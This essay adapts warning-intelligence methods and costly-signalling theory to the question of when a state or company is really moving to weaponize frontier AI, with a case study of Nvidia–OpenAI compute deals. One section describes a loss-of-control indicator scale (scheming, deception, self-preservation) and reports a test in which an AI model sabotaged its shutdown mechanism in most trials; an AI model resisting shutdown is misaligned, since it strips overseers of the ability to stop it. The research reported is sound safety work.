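# How to tell a real move to deploy or weaponize frontier AI from experiment, posturing or announcement

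## Exercises, attacks and the AI version of the question

Warning intelligence is the branch of intelligence work that tries to warn a government that another state is preparing to attack, while there is still time to respond. Cynthia Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) dates it as a separate specialty to the late 1940s, when the Berlin blockade and other early Cold War crises led small groups of American analysts to list the activities that might come before a war. These became known as indicator lists. An indicator is an observable step or event that bears on what an actor is doing or intends, such as a call-up of reservists or the arrival of ammunition trains near a border.

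A large military exercise produces many of the same indicators as preparations for an attack. Units leave their barracks, supplies move, senior officers gather and radio traffic rises. Egypt exploited this resemblance before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how the Egyptian army began holding yearly exercises near the Suez Canal in the late 1960s, each depicting an invasion of Israel, until Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops every year. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise, and it later publicly announced that it had released 20,000 reservists. Israel's senior commanders did not realise that this was more than an exercise until 5 October, the day before Egypt attacked.

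The same confusion had helped North Korea in June 1950. Grabo writes in *Strategic Warning* that American analysts who saw some of the North's final preparations took them for exercises because they did not expect an attack.

### What only an attack needs

Grabo spent some thirty years as a warning analyst for the US government and wrote a classified textbook on the subject in the early 1970s. The shorter public edition, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), argues that preparations for war differ from an exercise because they are real. An exercise rehearses part of a war plan, often on a small scale. An army that expects to fight has to do the rest as well, including things that almost never happen in peacetime.

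The crucial question about any unusual step is therefore how often it has occurred in peacetime, including in crises that ended without fighting, and how likely it would be except as a preparation for war. An indicator can be called a discriminator if it is much more likely when a move is real than when it is innocent or for show. Grabo's examples include laying mines in the sea approaches to a coast, releasing nuclear weapons to the control of field commanders, and posting interpreters or interrogation teams to front-line units, which would have no prisoners to question during an exercise.

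Logistics supplied the decisive evidence that the Soviet Union would invade Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Soviet Union announced exercises in and around the country throughout that summer, and much American reporting repeated the announcements as if they were accurate. The Soviet divisions near the border could have been there to frighten the Czechoslovak government, but the supply effort was harder to explain that way. Soviet authorities took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest to support the troops, and Grabo saw no conceivable need for this build-up except an invasion.

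Medical supply may distinguish war from peace more clearly than any other part of logistics. Troops going into combat need different drugs from troops on exercise, and far more of them, along with surgeons, blood and evacuation transport. Civilians feel some of this through medicine shortages or a sudden call-up of doctors. In February 2022, days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian forces set up field hospitals near the border, which Copple counts as a tactical warning.

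According to Grabo, analysts compile a list from three kinds of knowledge. The first is logic and long precedent, which show that any attacker must supply its forces, move or alert them, and give the order. The second is knowledge of a particular army's doctrine, which makes the list more specific. The third is what that state did in a recent war or crisis. Grabo valued this kind highly and preferred crises that ended in fighting, because then no one could doubt that the preparations had been genuine. American analysts revised their Soviet lists after 1968 for this reason.

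Grabo also insisted that ticking off items on a list has never produced a warning. Even a major crisis produces only a fraction of the items on a full list, and collectors see only a fraction of those. Some large preparations are defensive, and leaders can prepare completely and then change their minds. A discriminator therefore shows that the preparation is genuine, but not that an attack is certain.

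### The question for AI

The corresponding question about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) is which steps a state or developer would take if it were really moving to deploy or weaponize such a model, but would be unlikely to take otherwise. No one has yet validated a list of such steps.

An actor with a powerful model may be doing any of four things. Suppose a state has a model that is very good at finding software flaws.

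- **Experimenting.** A military laboratory runs the model against a copy of a power company's control system to learn what it can break.
- **Posturing.** The state stages a demonstration for foreign attachés, although no unit has orders or training to use the model. Posturing means taking or displaying steps in order to influence observers, without the commitment that those steps suggest.
- **Announcing.** A minister tells parliament that the armed forces will have AI cyber units within two years. The minister may be sincere, but the speech itself commits the state to little.
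- **Really moving.** A command assigns the model to a unit, gives the unit a list of foreign networks, obtains access to those networks and settles who may order an attack.

The model is identical in all four cases, so an observer could test it fully and still not know which one was under way. Experiments are weak evidence because they may reflect only a wish to be ready. Grabo treated intensive training as a long-range sign for the same reason. Announcements are also hard to interpret. An article in War on the Rocks observes that leaders have strong incentives to posture, bluff or deceive, and that analysts often had good reason to discount public statements in the past. Yet Russia's open talk of annexing Ukrainian territory was part of the early warning in 2022, and governments that refused to take Vladimir Putin seriously were caught off guard.

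What the actor is moving towards also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. A question about the use of force can keep the first two thresholds, but it needs weaponization as the third instead of the transformation of society.

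A model reaches a capability threshold when it can do a specified dangerous thing, even if nobody intends to use it and its developer keeps it on an isolated machine. AI developers set these thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that sets a threshold at a model that could coach a non-expert through producing and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

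Deployment means using a model for real work, inside or outside the developer's organisation. A company that uses a model to write its production code has deployed it, even without a public release.

Weaponization turns a capability into something a force can use to cause harm, with targets, operators, supporting systems and authority to use it. States have already weaponized some AI. The US intelligence community's 2026 annual threat assessment notes the use of AI in combat, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). But "AI in combat" can mean anything from sorting images to selecting targets, so the phrase alone does not show that a state has weaponized a frontier model.

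An actor can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. Most deployed models are not weapons, and a force can weaponize a modest model while a far more capable one stays in the laboratory.

### Where the comparison with armies breaks down

Unlike a tank division, an AI model that finds software flaws has civilian uses, because a firm can repair the same flaws that a military would exploit. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of current controls on AI weaponization, cites research showing that systems built for drug discovery can readily generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them not on existing regulatory watchlists. The paper also argues that small, specialised models can be dangerous, so an observer who watches only the largest systems may miss them.

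Grabo held that a build-up of ground forces beyond any reasonable defensive need was often the best single indicator of aggressive intent. That test requires some idea of a normal level, and dual use makes it harder to apply to AI. A state that builds up a lot of AI computing power can point to commercial demand, and there is no agreed figure above which that explanation fails.

The next difficulty is that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be copied like any other file at almost no cost. An armoured division needs trains, fuel and days or weeks to reach a border, but an actor whose computers are already running could go from testing a model to using it widely without any movement that a satellite would catch. The computers are much easier to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify international AI agreements, judges that a facility with the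 computing power of 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit) would be difficult to conceal, though not impossible. Finding the building shows that an actor has computing capacity, but not how the actor is using it.

Deployment can also be hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that an actor who used AI only inside one organisation, for instance to speed up its own AI research, could delay the wider effects that would otherwise reveal it. Grabo advises analysts to separate what they know has not happened from what they had little chance of seeing, and to avoid writing that they "have no evidence" of a step when the evidence was never likely to reach them. When there are no reports of internal deployment, it usually belongs in the second category.

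The most serious gap is the lack of past cases to learn from. Grabo's analysts could study Korea, Hungary and Czechoslovakia to see which preparations had come before real attacks. Outside observers have no comparable set of cases in which a state or company is known to have gone from having a frontier AI capability to committing to use it as a weapon, and none in which an actor took similar steps and stopped. Without such cases, no one can measure how much more often a given step accompanies a real move than a false one, and any method of telling them apart depends on that ratio.

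Doctrine helps somewhat where armed forces publish it. Otherwise the analyst has to work out what a force must have before it can use a model to cause harm. These requirements include people trained to operate it, connections to sensors, weapons or target networks, computers that will keep working under attack, and rules about who may give the order. An experiment can do without most of these, so they are reasonable candidates for discriminators, like the field hospital, though no one has tested them against events as analysts tested the military ones.

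### Schemes that watch the model

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation, applies the warning method to a different danger from AI, in which a system escapes its authorised limits and its operators can no longer restrain it or restore it to a safe state. The paper proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and drift in a model's behaviour over time. It places the evidence for them on a scale of five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

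| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no sign of the indicators |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several indicators together, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
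| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

The scheme is based partly on an experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In 79 of 100 initial trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to continue its task. The institute takes no formal position on which level the world has reached.

The institute quotes the US military's definition of an indicator, which concerns an adversary's intention or capability, but its own definition concerns the behaviour of AI systems. This suits loss of control, where the model is the source of danger, but makes the scale a poor guide to the decisions of governments and companies. A force preparing an attack would want a model that obeys every instruction, and such a model would be rated level 0.

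The safety frameworks also set thresholds by what a model can do. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that planners should reconsider their assumptions when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They add that developers monitoring the degree of automation from within would get far more reliable results than outsiders inferring it from indirect signals. Inferring an actor's intentions from outside requires the same caution and is probably harder still.

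### Acting before the warning is clear

Looking for signs that distinguish real moves from exercises can encourage governments to wait until such a sign appears. Copple, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that waiting is an error. American planners have traditionally divided warning into ambiguous and unambiguous, and have often assumed that unambiguous warning will arrive in time for final preparations. At one planning session Copple attended, officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to agree on what would count as unambiguous warning and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

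Pearl Harbor is one of Copple's two main cases. The US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November 1941 and knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, and on the morning of the attack radar operators on Oahu reported approaching aircraft. The two commanders in Hawaii had grounds to act but waited for information that would settle the matter. The other case is Israel in 1973, where the failure came partly from relying on a list of preconditions for war. Israeli intelligence believed Egypt would not attack without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack. Egypt had devised a plan that did not need the aircraft, so analysts watching the airfields missed what was happening on the ground. A similar list for AI would be more prone to this mistake, because it would rest on guesses about what an actor needs, with no past case to correct them.

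Copple concludes that governments should base their plans on ambiguous warning, drawn from an adversary's posture and readiness for war. Grabo's work on timing supports this conclusion. The large movements of troops and supplies that are easiest to see often begin weeks or months before an attack. The last steps, such as issuing ammunition and final orders, are easy to hide, and the final days may even look quiet.

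Copple gives little attention to the drawbacks of acting early. Grabo cites a study of 162 planned attack dates, about 44 per cent of which were postponed, so even a correct warning could look like a false alarm and make the next one less credible. For at least a year before June 1950, reports that North Korea was about to invade arrived about once a month, and analysts believed the last one no more than the others. No one knows how many false alarms a given AI indicator would raise, so the safest first response to an ambiguous sign is probably to collect more information. Grabo likewise held that an intelligence service's first duty in a developing crisis was to make sure its collectors were alert and in use.

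## How a costly step can separate a real move from a show

Suppose analysts are watching a state that has a model very good at finding software flaws. They put the chance that it is really moving to weaponize the model at 5 per cent. Then they learn that the state has taken a new step, such as training a military unit to operate the model. How far this news should change their estimate depends on the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the step if the move is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the move is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the result:

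posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If analysts put the chance of a real move at 5 per cent before the news, their prior odds are 1 to 19. If the step is three times as likely under a real move as under a show, their posterior odds, after the news, are 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. If it is 20 times as likely, they are 20 to 19, or about 51 per cent. If it is equally likely in both cases, the estimate stays at 5 per cent, however alarming the step looks.

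A ratio of 20 produces only an even chance here because the starting estimate is just 5 per cent. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 states in this position are really moving. If 80 per cent of those 50 take the step and 4 per cent of the other 950 do, analysts will see it 78 times, 40 times from a state that is really moving and 38 times from one that is not. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. With the same ratio, analysts who began at 1 per cent would finish at about 17 per cent, and those who began at 20 per cent would finish at about 83 per cent.

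These percentages are invented, and any figures for AI would be guesses too. The formula is still worth using because it makes analysts estimate how often the step would appear if no real move were under way, which they can easily neglect to do.

### Expensive steps that prove little

A new data centre can cost billions of dollars and still be weak evidence of a move to weaponize AI, because a state or company with commercial customers would want one anyway. If 90 per cent of the actors making a real move would build one, and 60 per cent of the others would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the estimated probability of a real move from 5 per cent to about 7. A written order allowing a named commander to use the model against foreign networks is much better evidence, even though it costs almost nothing to draft, because an actor that is only experimenting has little reason to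 draft one.

A step is better evidence of a real move the less attractive it would be to an actor who is not making the move. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a credible signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not cost an honest sender anything. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, describe the same condition in a formal model where a defender knows whether it would really fight for a disputed object but a challenger does not. A resolved defender can show its resolve by "burning money", for instance on exercises or mobilisation, but it must burn enough that an unresolved defender would rather not copy it.

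Sawada and colleagues also show that spending can signal a lack of resolve. In their proposal, a state commits in advance, by law or through an automated system, to a rule for which costly action it will take once it knows its own resolve. Observers who know the rule can infer the state's resolve from the action, even if the action costs little. When the state was already likely to be resolved, the best rule has a resolved state do nothing and an unresolved one burn money. An observer who saw the spending but did not know the rule would wrongly conclude that the state was resolved.

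### What faking does to the ratio

Spoofing means producing an indicator without the real move behind it, and even a little of it can make the indicator much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a step appears in 80 per cent of real moves and 4 per cent of other cases, a ratio of 20. If one in ten of the actors who would not otherwise have taken the step did so for show, it would appear in 13.6 per cent of the cases without a real move (the original 4 per cent plus a tenth of the other 96). The ratio would fall to about 6. An analyst who put the probability of a real move at 5 per cent before seeing the step would then raise it to about 24 per cent instead of 51.

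Concealment lowers the ratio by making the step less visible in real moves. If half the actors who would have shown the step hide it, observers see it in only 40 per cent of real moves, and the ratio drops from 20 to 10. This weakens the indicator less than faking by a tenth of the actors who are not making a real move. If both happen, the ratio is about 3.

An actor may fake a move or hide one, depending on what it wants others to believe. Yoder distinguishes coercive bargaining, in which states exaggerate their willingness to fight to win concessions, from reassurance, in which they play down hostile aims to avoid opposition. A state that hopes to deter a rival with an AI weapon would want to appear to have one in service already, while a state that fears sanctions or a preventive attack would want its work to look like a research project. The same government may have both motives towards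 different rivals, or towards one rival on different issues.

A fake signal may stop working when real ones are too rare. The harmless scarlet kingsnake, for example, has stripes very like those of the venomous coral snake. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that this resemblance protects the kingsnake as long as coral snakes are common enough for predators to avoid anything with the pattern. Real moves to weaponize frontier AI are probably much rarer than coral snakes, so an indicator that many actors faked ought to lose credibility. But analysts, unlike a predator that bites a kingsnake, may never learn that a display was empty, so they may keep trusting the indicator.

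Publishing a list of indicators could make the problem worse. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) examines how far a signal stops tracking what it stands for once senders know its role in an incentive scheme. Rosenstock studies companies that want to appear socially responsible, but a government that wanted to appear dangerous could use a public list in the same way.

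### Four ways for a step to be costly

Most work on costly signals between states starts from the distinction between tying hands and sinking costs in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997). A leader ties hands by making a commitment that will be embarrassing to break, and sinks costs by paying for something up front, such as a mobilisation. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that the two differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two properties gives four types of signal.

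CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Type | When the sender pays | Effect of following through | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it backs down | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in test facilities |
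| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret, work on investment standards, alternative design principles |

CSET develops the idea in three case studies: military AI and autonomy, the US government's promotion of AI that respects democratic values, and companies' release of large language models. The third includes Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another firm had released a similarly capable product. CSET treats the delay as an installment cost, presumably because Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited.

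Nearly all of these examples are ways to appear careful or responsible, so an observer looking for a real move towards weaponization has to reverse them. The AI equivalents suggested below are untested inferences.

A president's public promise to field an AI cyber force by a certain date would be an example of tying hands. The evidence that such promises bind leaders is not strong. Sawada and colleagues note that studies find backing down does leaders some political harm, but that there is less evidence that the harm is usually enough to commit a state. When the harm is too small, a state that lacks resolve can make the same promise as one that has it, then retreat if challenged.

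A purpose-built range for testing AI weapons would be partly a sunk cost, since the state has spent the money whatever it does next. Pure cases are rare. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building it is a sunk cost, but maintaining it is an installment cost, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year. A permanent staff of AI operators would also be an installment cost. Observers may discount installment costs because the payments lie in the future and the state might stop making them.

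Reducible costs come closest to what warning analysts look for. The sender spends now on something that will make fighting less costly later, so the spending is worthwhile only if it fights. Quek's examples include buying weapons early, building bomb shelters and evacuating civilians from a border. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. This was one of the key pieces of intelligence that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement, so Grabo's medical indicator seems to have influenced him. For AI, the nearest equivalents are probably the things a force needs before it can use a model to cause harm, such as access to an enemy's networks. These lose much of their value if the state never uses the weapon.

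### What Quek's experiments found

Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults in December 2017, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Every participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one type of cost, with its size set at random to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. In the reducible version, for example, X had already incurred the cost and would get the full value back if it went to war. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

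| Type of cost | Average rating, cost 0 | Average rating, cost 2 | Average rating, cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When costs were low, only reducible costs made the threat more credible. Small sunk or tied-hands costs did no better than none, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Large sunk and tied-hands costs did raise credibility, but even increasing installment costs from 0 to 10 had no statistically significant effect.

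It is safer to compare ratings within a row than between rows. A threat that costs nothing is the same threat under all four types, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of each version probably affected the answers.

The larger limitation is that the participants were judging an imaginary threat. Their answers show which costs people find convincing, but an analyst needs to know which costs real movers incur more often than pretenders, which may not be the same ones. In an earlier game that Quek describes, players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal did carry information. But the players who faced them were just as likely to give way without it. Costless threats can also persuade people: in the sunk-cost experiment, 54 per cent of those who read about one found it credible. An announcement about military AI might therefore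 impress people far more than its likelihood ratio justifies.

### Actors who can afford a show

One objection is that a rich actor can afford to take a costly step just for show. A sum that would strain a small country may be minor for a superpower or one of the largest technology companies, so the same step should have a lower likelihood ratio when a rich actor takes it.

The objection is right about money, but the price also has to be weighed against what the pretender would gain if others believed the show. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Paying a sunk cost would not help much, because an aggressive government pretending to be restrained would gain even more from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one would, and would spend the same amount.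 Similarly, a government that wanted to look stronger than it was might be willing to spend several billion dollars on the appearance of an AI weapon if that would deter a war.

Scarce staff, time, secrecy and spare capacity are better things to watch than spending, because they are harder to buy. A superpower can fill a building with servers for the cameras, but it has few people who can adapt a frontier model for military use, and every month they spend on a show is lost to real work. Even in 1962 the United States could not sustain every display of readiness for long. Sawada and colleagues quote a record of the Cuban crisis in which Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted the bomber force to stand down as soon as possible because the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. A rich state usually has more of these scarce resources too, so an analyst should still estimate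 the ratio separately for each actor.

A costly step is also less likely to be a show if the actor has tried hard to hide it, because a show only works if someone sees it. The step could still be a secret experiment, or the actor could have leaked it deliberately and made the leak look like a discovery.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is something an actor does or says for others to read, like a speech or a parade. An index is a by-product of what the actor is or does, which observers believe it cannot easily manipulate. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), a profile of Jervis's work, describes indices as too costly to fake, or too integral to the actor's make-up. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a nightclub bouncer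 deliberately flexes his biceps at an unruly customer, but the size of the muscles is an honest index of his strength.

The same event can be a signal, meant for observers, or an index, a by-product of real preparation. A government may order hospitals to prepare for casualties because it expects them, or because it hopes that foreign spies will report the order. For frontier AI, a televised demonstration is plainly a signal. If a company's civilian products are short of engineers because the defence ministry has taken them, the shortage is closer to an index, though it becomes less reliable evidence once the ministry realises that observers are tracking it.

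An index also depends on the observer's theory of how things work. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of unrest inside a rival state. An official who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens will see the unrest as a sign of aggression, while one who doesn't will ignore it. Israeli analysts in 1973 treated Egypt's lack of long-range aircraft as an index of peace because they were wrong about what Egypt needed. An AI analyst who watches only the largest data centres could make the same mistake.

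Yarhi-Milo also studied which indicators observers actually use, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how Britain viewed Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations viewed the Soviet Union. Political leaders often relied on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence organisations gave priority to the adversary's military inventory, which they had long experience of counting. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who was right, but the findings suggest that leaders may give too much weight to a striking AI demonstration, and that intelligence agencies may give too much weight to the number of chips because it is easier to measure than intentions.

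### Five tests for an indicator

Even without measured ratios, an analyst can judge whether an indicator's ratio is likely to be high or low by asking five questions about the indicator.

1. How much would the step cost an actor who is not making the move? This includes lost staff, time, secrecy and options as well as money, and the analyst should compare it with what the actor could gain from a successful bluff. A step that also pays for itself commercially does badly on this test.

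2. How easily can the actor reverse it? A reversible step is cheaper to take for show, and it says less about next year even when it is sincere. Patell and Guest point out that standard signalling models assume an actor's aims stay fixed, while real governments change both their personnel and their minds. Companies change course too. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking abilities and gave selected partners access instead, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes. By September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it was trying to relax some of the safeguards on the initial release of Mythos and Fable, because customers were concerned about how often the models refused requests.

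3. How many innocent explanations does it have? The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) observes that evacuating civilians in a crisis might be simple prudence but could look like a step towards war. Dual use makes this test harder still for AI, because militaries can cheaply repurpose civilian models, as Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma*. The number of explanations matters less than how common they are, and one very ordinary explanation, such as commercial demand, can be enough to ruin an indicator.

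4. Can outsiders see it? This does not change what the step would mean, but it decides whether anyone will be able to use it. Satellites can photograph a construction site, and the public can read many procurement notices. An order giving a commander authority to use a model may be known only to the people who received it, and to any foreign service that has penetrated their communications.

5. How easily could the actor fake it, or hide the real thing? These need separate answers. A press release is easy to fake, and the actor has no wish to hide it. Access to a foreign power grid's computers is hard to fake convincingly, but the actor has every reason to hide it and may succeed for years.

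Few steps are likely to do well on all five, and AI may not have one as good as the field hospital. The steps that are easiest to see from outside tend to have commercial explanations or to work well as a show. Target lists and orders to use a weapon have few innocent explanations, but they usually stay secret.

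## Compute contracts and data-centre construction

Heavy use of a frontier model requires a lot of compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. These chips sit in buildings that can draw as much power as a small city, so compute is the part of an AI programme that outsiders can see best. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the largest sites with satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to a working site at under two years, so an observer may learn of new capacity many months before it opens.

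An analyst looking at a compute project has to find out whether the actor is building what it announced and what the capacity is for. Public evidence is fairly good on the first question but poor on the second, which is the only one that bears on weaponization.

### The ladder of commitment

Actors usually acquire compute in stages, which the table below lists from the weakest commitment to the strongest. The order is a working judgement that no one has tested against past cases.

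| Rung | What the actor has spent | What it can undo or resell | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Staff time and some reputation | Almost everything | Only that someone made it |
| Non-binding letter | Negotiating time, legal fees, some reputation | Almost everything, since either side can let the letter lapse | Who signed, and the headline terms |
| Take-or-pay contract | A legal promise to pay, whether or not it uses the capacity | It may find someone to take over the contract, but otherwise still owes the money | Company filings, often with parts blacked out |
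| Site with power and cooling | Land, buildings and grid connections, often worth billions of dollars | It can sell or let the site, mainly to other computing firms | Permits and satellite images |
| Installed chips | Usually the largest part of the total cost | It can rent out or resell the chips while demand lasts | Sales records, and signs that the cooling is running |
| Capacity assigned to a purpose | Income from other users, and staff | Often everything, within days | Very little |

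Companies sometimes announce very large sums before anyone is committed to spending them. In its results for the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, listed partnerships with six financial firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, "subject to definitive agreements". Until the partners sign those agreements, they can shrink the plan or drop it at little cost.

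A take-or-pay contract is the first rung at which backing out is expensive, but the buyer may be able to pass the cost to someone else. Jon Peddie Research reports that when Nvidia announced the same results, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had signed data-centre leases of about 15 years and expected to reassign them to third parties. The leases are good evidence that somebody will use the buildings, but not of who it will be.

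Construction is harder to fake than a contract. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed cooling for only 350 megawatts at Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre in Tennessee, despite claims that it had reached 1 gigawatt. Chips overheat without cooling, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a site can run. The claim was premature rather than empty, because by November Epoch rated Colossus 2 the largest AI data centre in the world.

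Unlike the other rungs on the ladder, the last one requires no buying or building. An owner can assign running chips to a new purpose, so the most informative step may also be the cheapest and least visible.

A booming market also makes the middle rungs less convincing than their price suggests, because a government that bought chips only to look serious could later rent them out and recover much of the money. It would only need to find a tenant, whereas a state can recover Quek's reducible costs only by going to war. Companies already rent chips to each other for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI lists Musk's company SpaceXAI as the owner of an older site, Colossus 1, and Anthropic, a competing developer, as its user.

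### From a $100 billion letter to a lease in Ohio

On 22 September 2025, OpenAI announced a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of data centres, enough to hold millions of chips (OpenAI, 2025). Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt came into service. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. The companies looked forward to settling the details "in the coming weeks".

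Ten weeks later, Nvidia and OpenAI had no contract. Kress told investors on 2 December that the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage (Fortune, 2025). At the end of January, the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that the company would invest one step at a time (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'*). When asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, Huang said that was up to OpenAI.

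Later in February the companies abandoned the $100 billion framework for a simpler plan, in which Nvidia would buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares. eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet*, which relies on the Financial Times, observes that the companies could rewrite the arrangement without breaking it because they had never formalised it. In June Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reported that Nvidia would ship its new Vera Rubin chips to OpenAI that autumn. Deliveries would be real progress towards the promised gigawatt, though the chips would still need to be brought into operation.

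A firmer commitment followed in August 2026, when Nvidia (2026) announced that SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, would build a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The plan is for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, opening in phases from 2028. Nvidia agreed to provide credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on the rest. The first phase should supply 800 megawatts, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

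This deal also shrank before it was signed. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion, cut it to less than $120 billion and signed at a maximum of $105 billion. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* (2026) attributes the reduction to investors' worries about Nvidia's exposure. OpenAI was still negotiating a binding lease when news of the cut came out three days before the signing.

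The $105 billion in Ohio is the most that Nvidia might have to pay under a guarantee, whereas the $100 billion in the original letter was money that Nvidia would put into OpenAI. The guarantee is still a serious risk, because the maximum slightly exceeds the $99 billion in cash and marketable securities that Nvidia (2026) held at the end of July. Outsiders can check some of this, because Nvidia filed the guarantee with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nvidia blacked out the tenant's name in the filing, as The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes, but its press release had already named OpenAI.

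Eleven months after the letter, the planned investment had fallen to less than a third of its original maximum, and the companies had a long lease on a campus that would not open until 2028. Nvidia did not present the Ohio campus as the fulfilment of the letter. Anyone who had read the letter as a commitment to 10 gigawatts would have overestimated the investment, though they would have been right that OpenAI wanted a great deal of compute.

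One deal cannot show how often such letters fail, but this one suggests that they are meant for investors. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, describe the Ohio agreement as the latest case of Nvidia financing infrastructure built around its own chips, which helps drive demand for them. Chip sellers have commercial reasons to announce enormous projects, as do developers that need to raise money. An analyst looking for signals to foreign governments could easily misread this kind of posturing.

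### What sales records and satellites reveal

*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

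It is much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI has identified facilities housing only about 15 per cent of the total. That figure appears to date from the launch of its public database, when the stock of chips was smaller. Epoch calculated then that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered. The share is low partly because Epoch was looking only for the largest sites, and a search of smaller ones would raise it.

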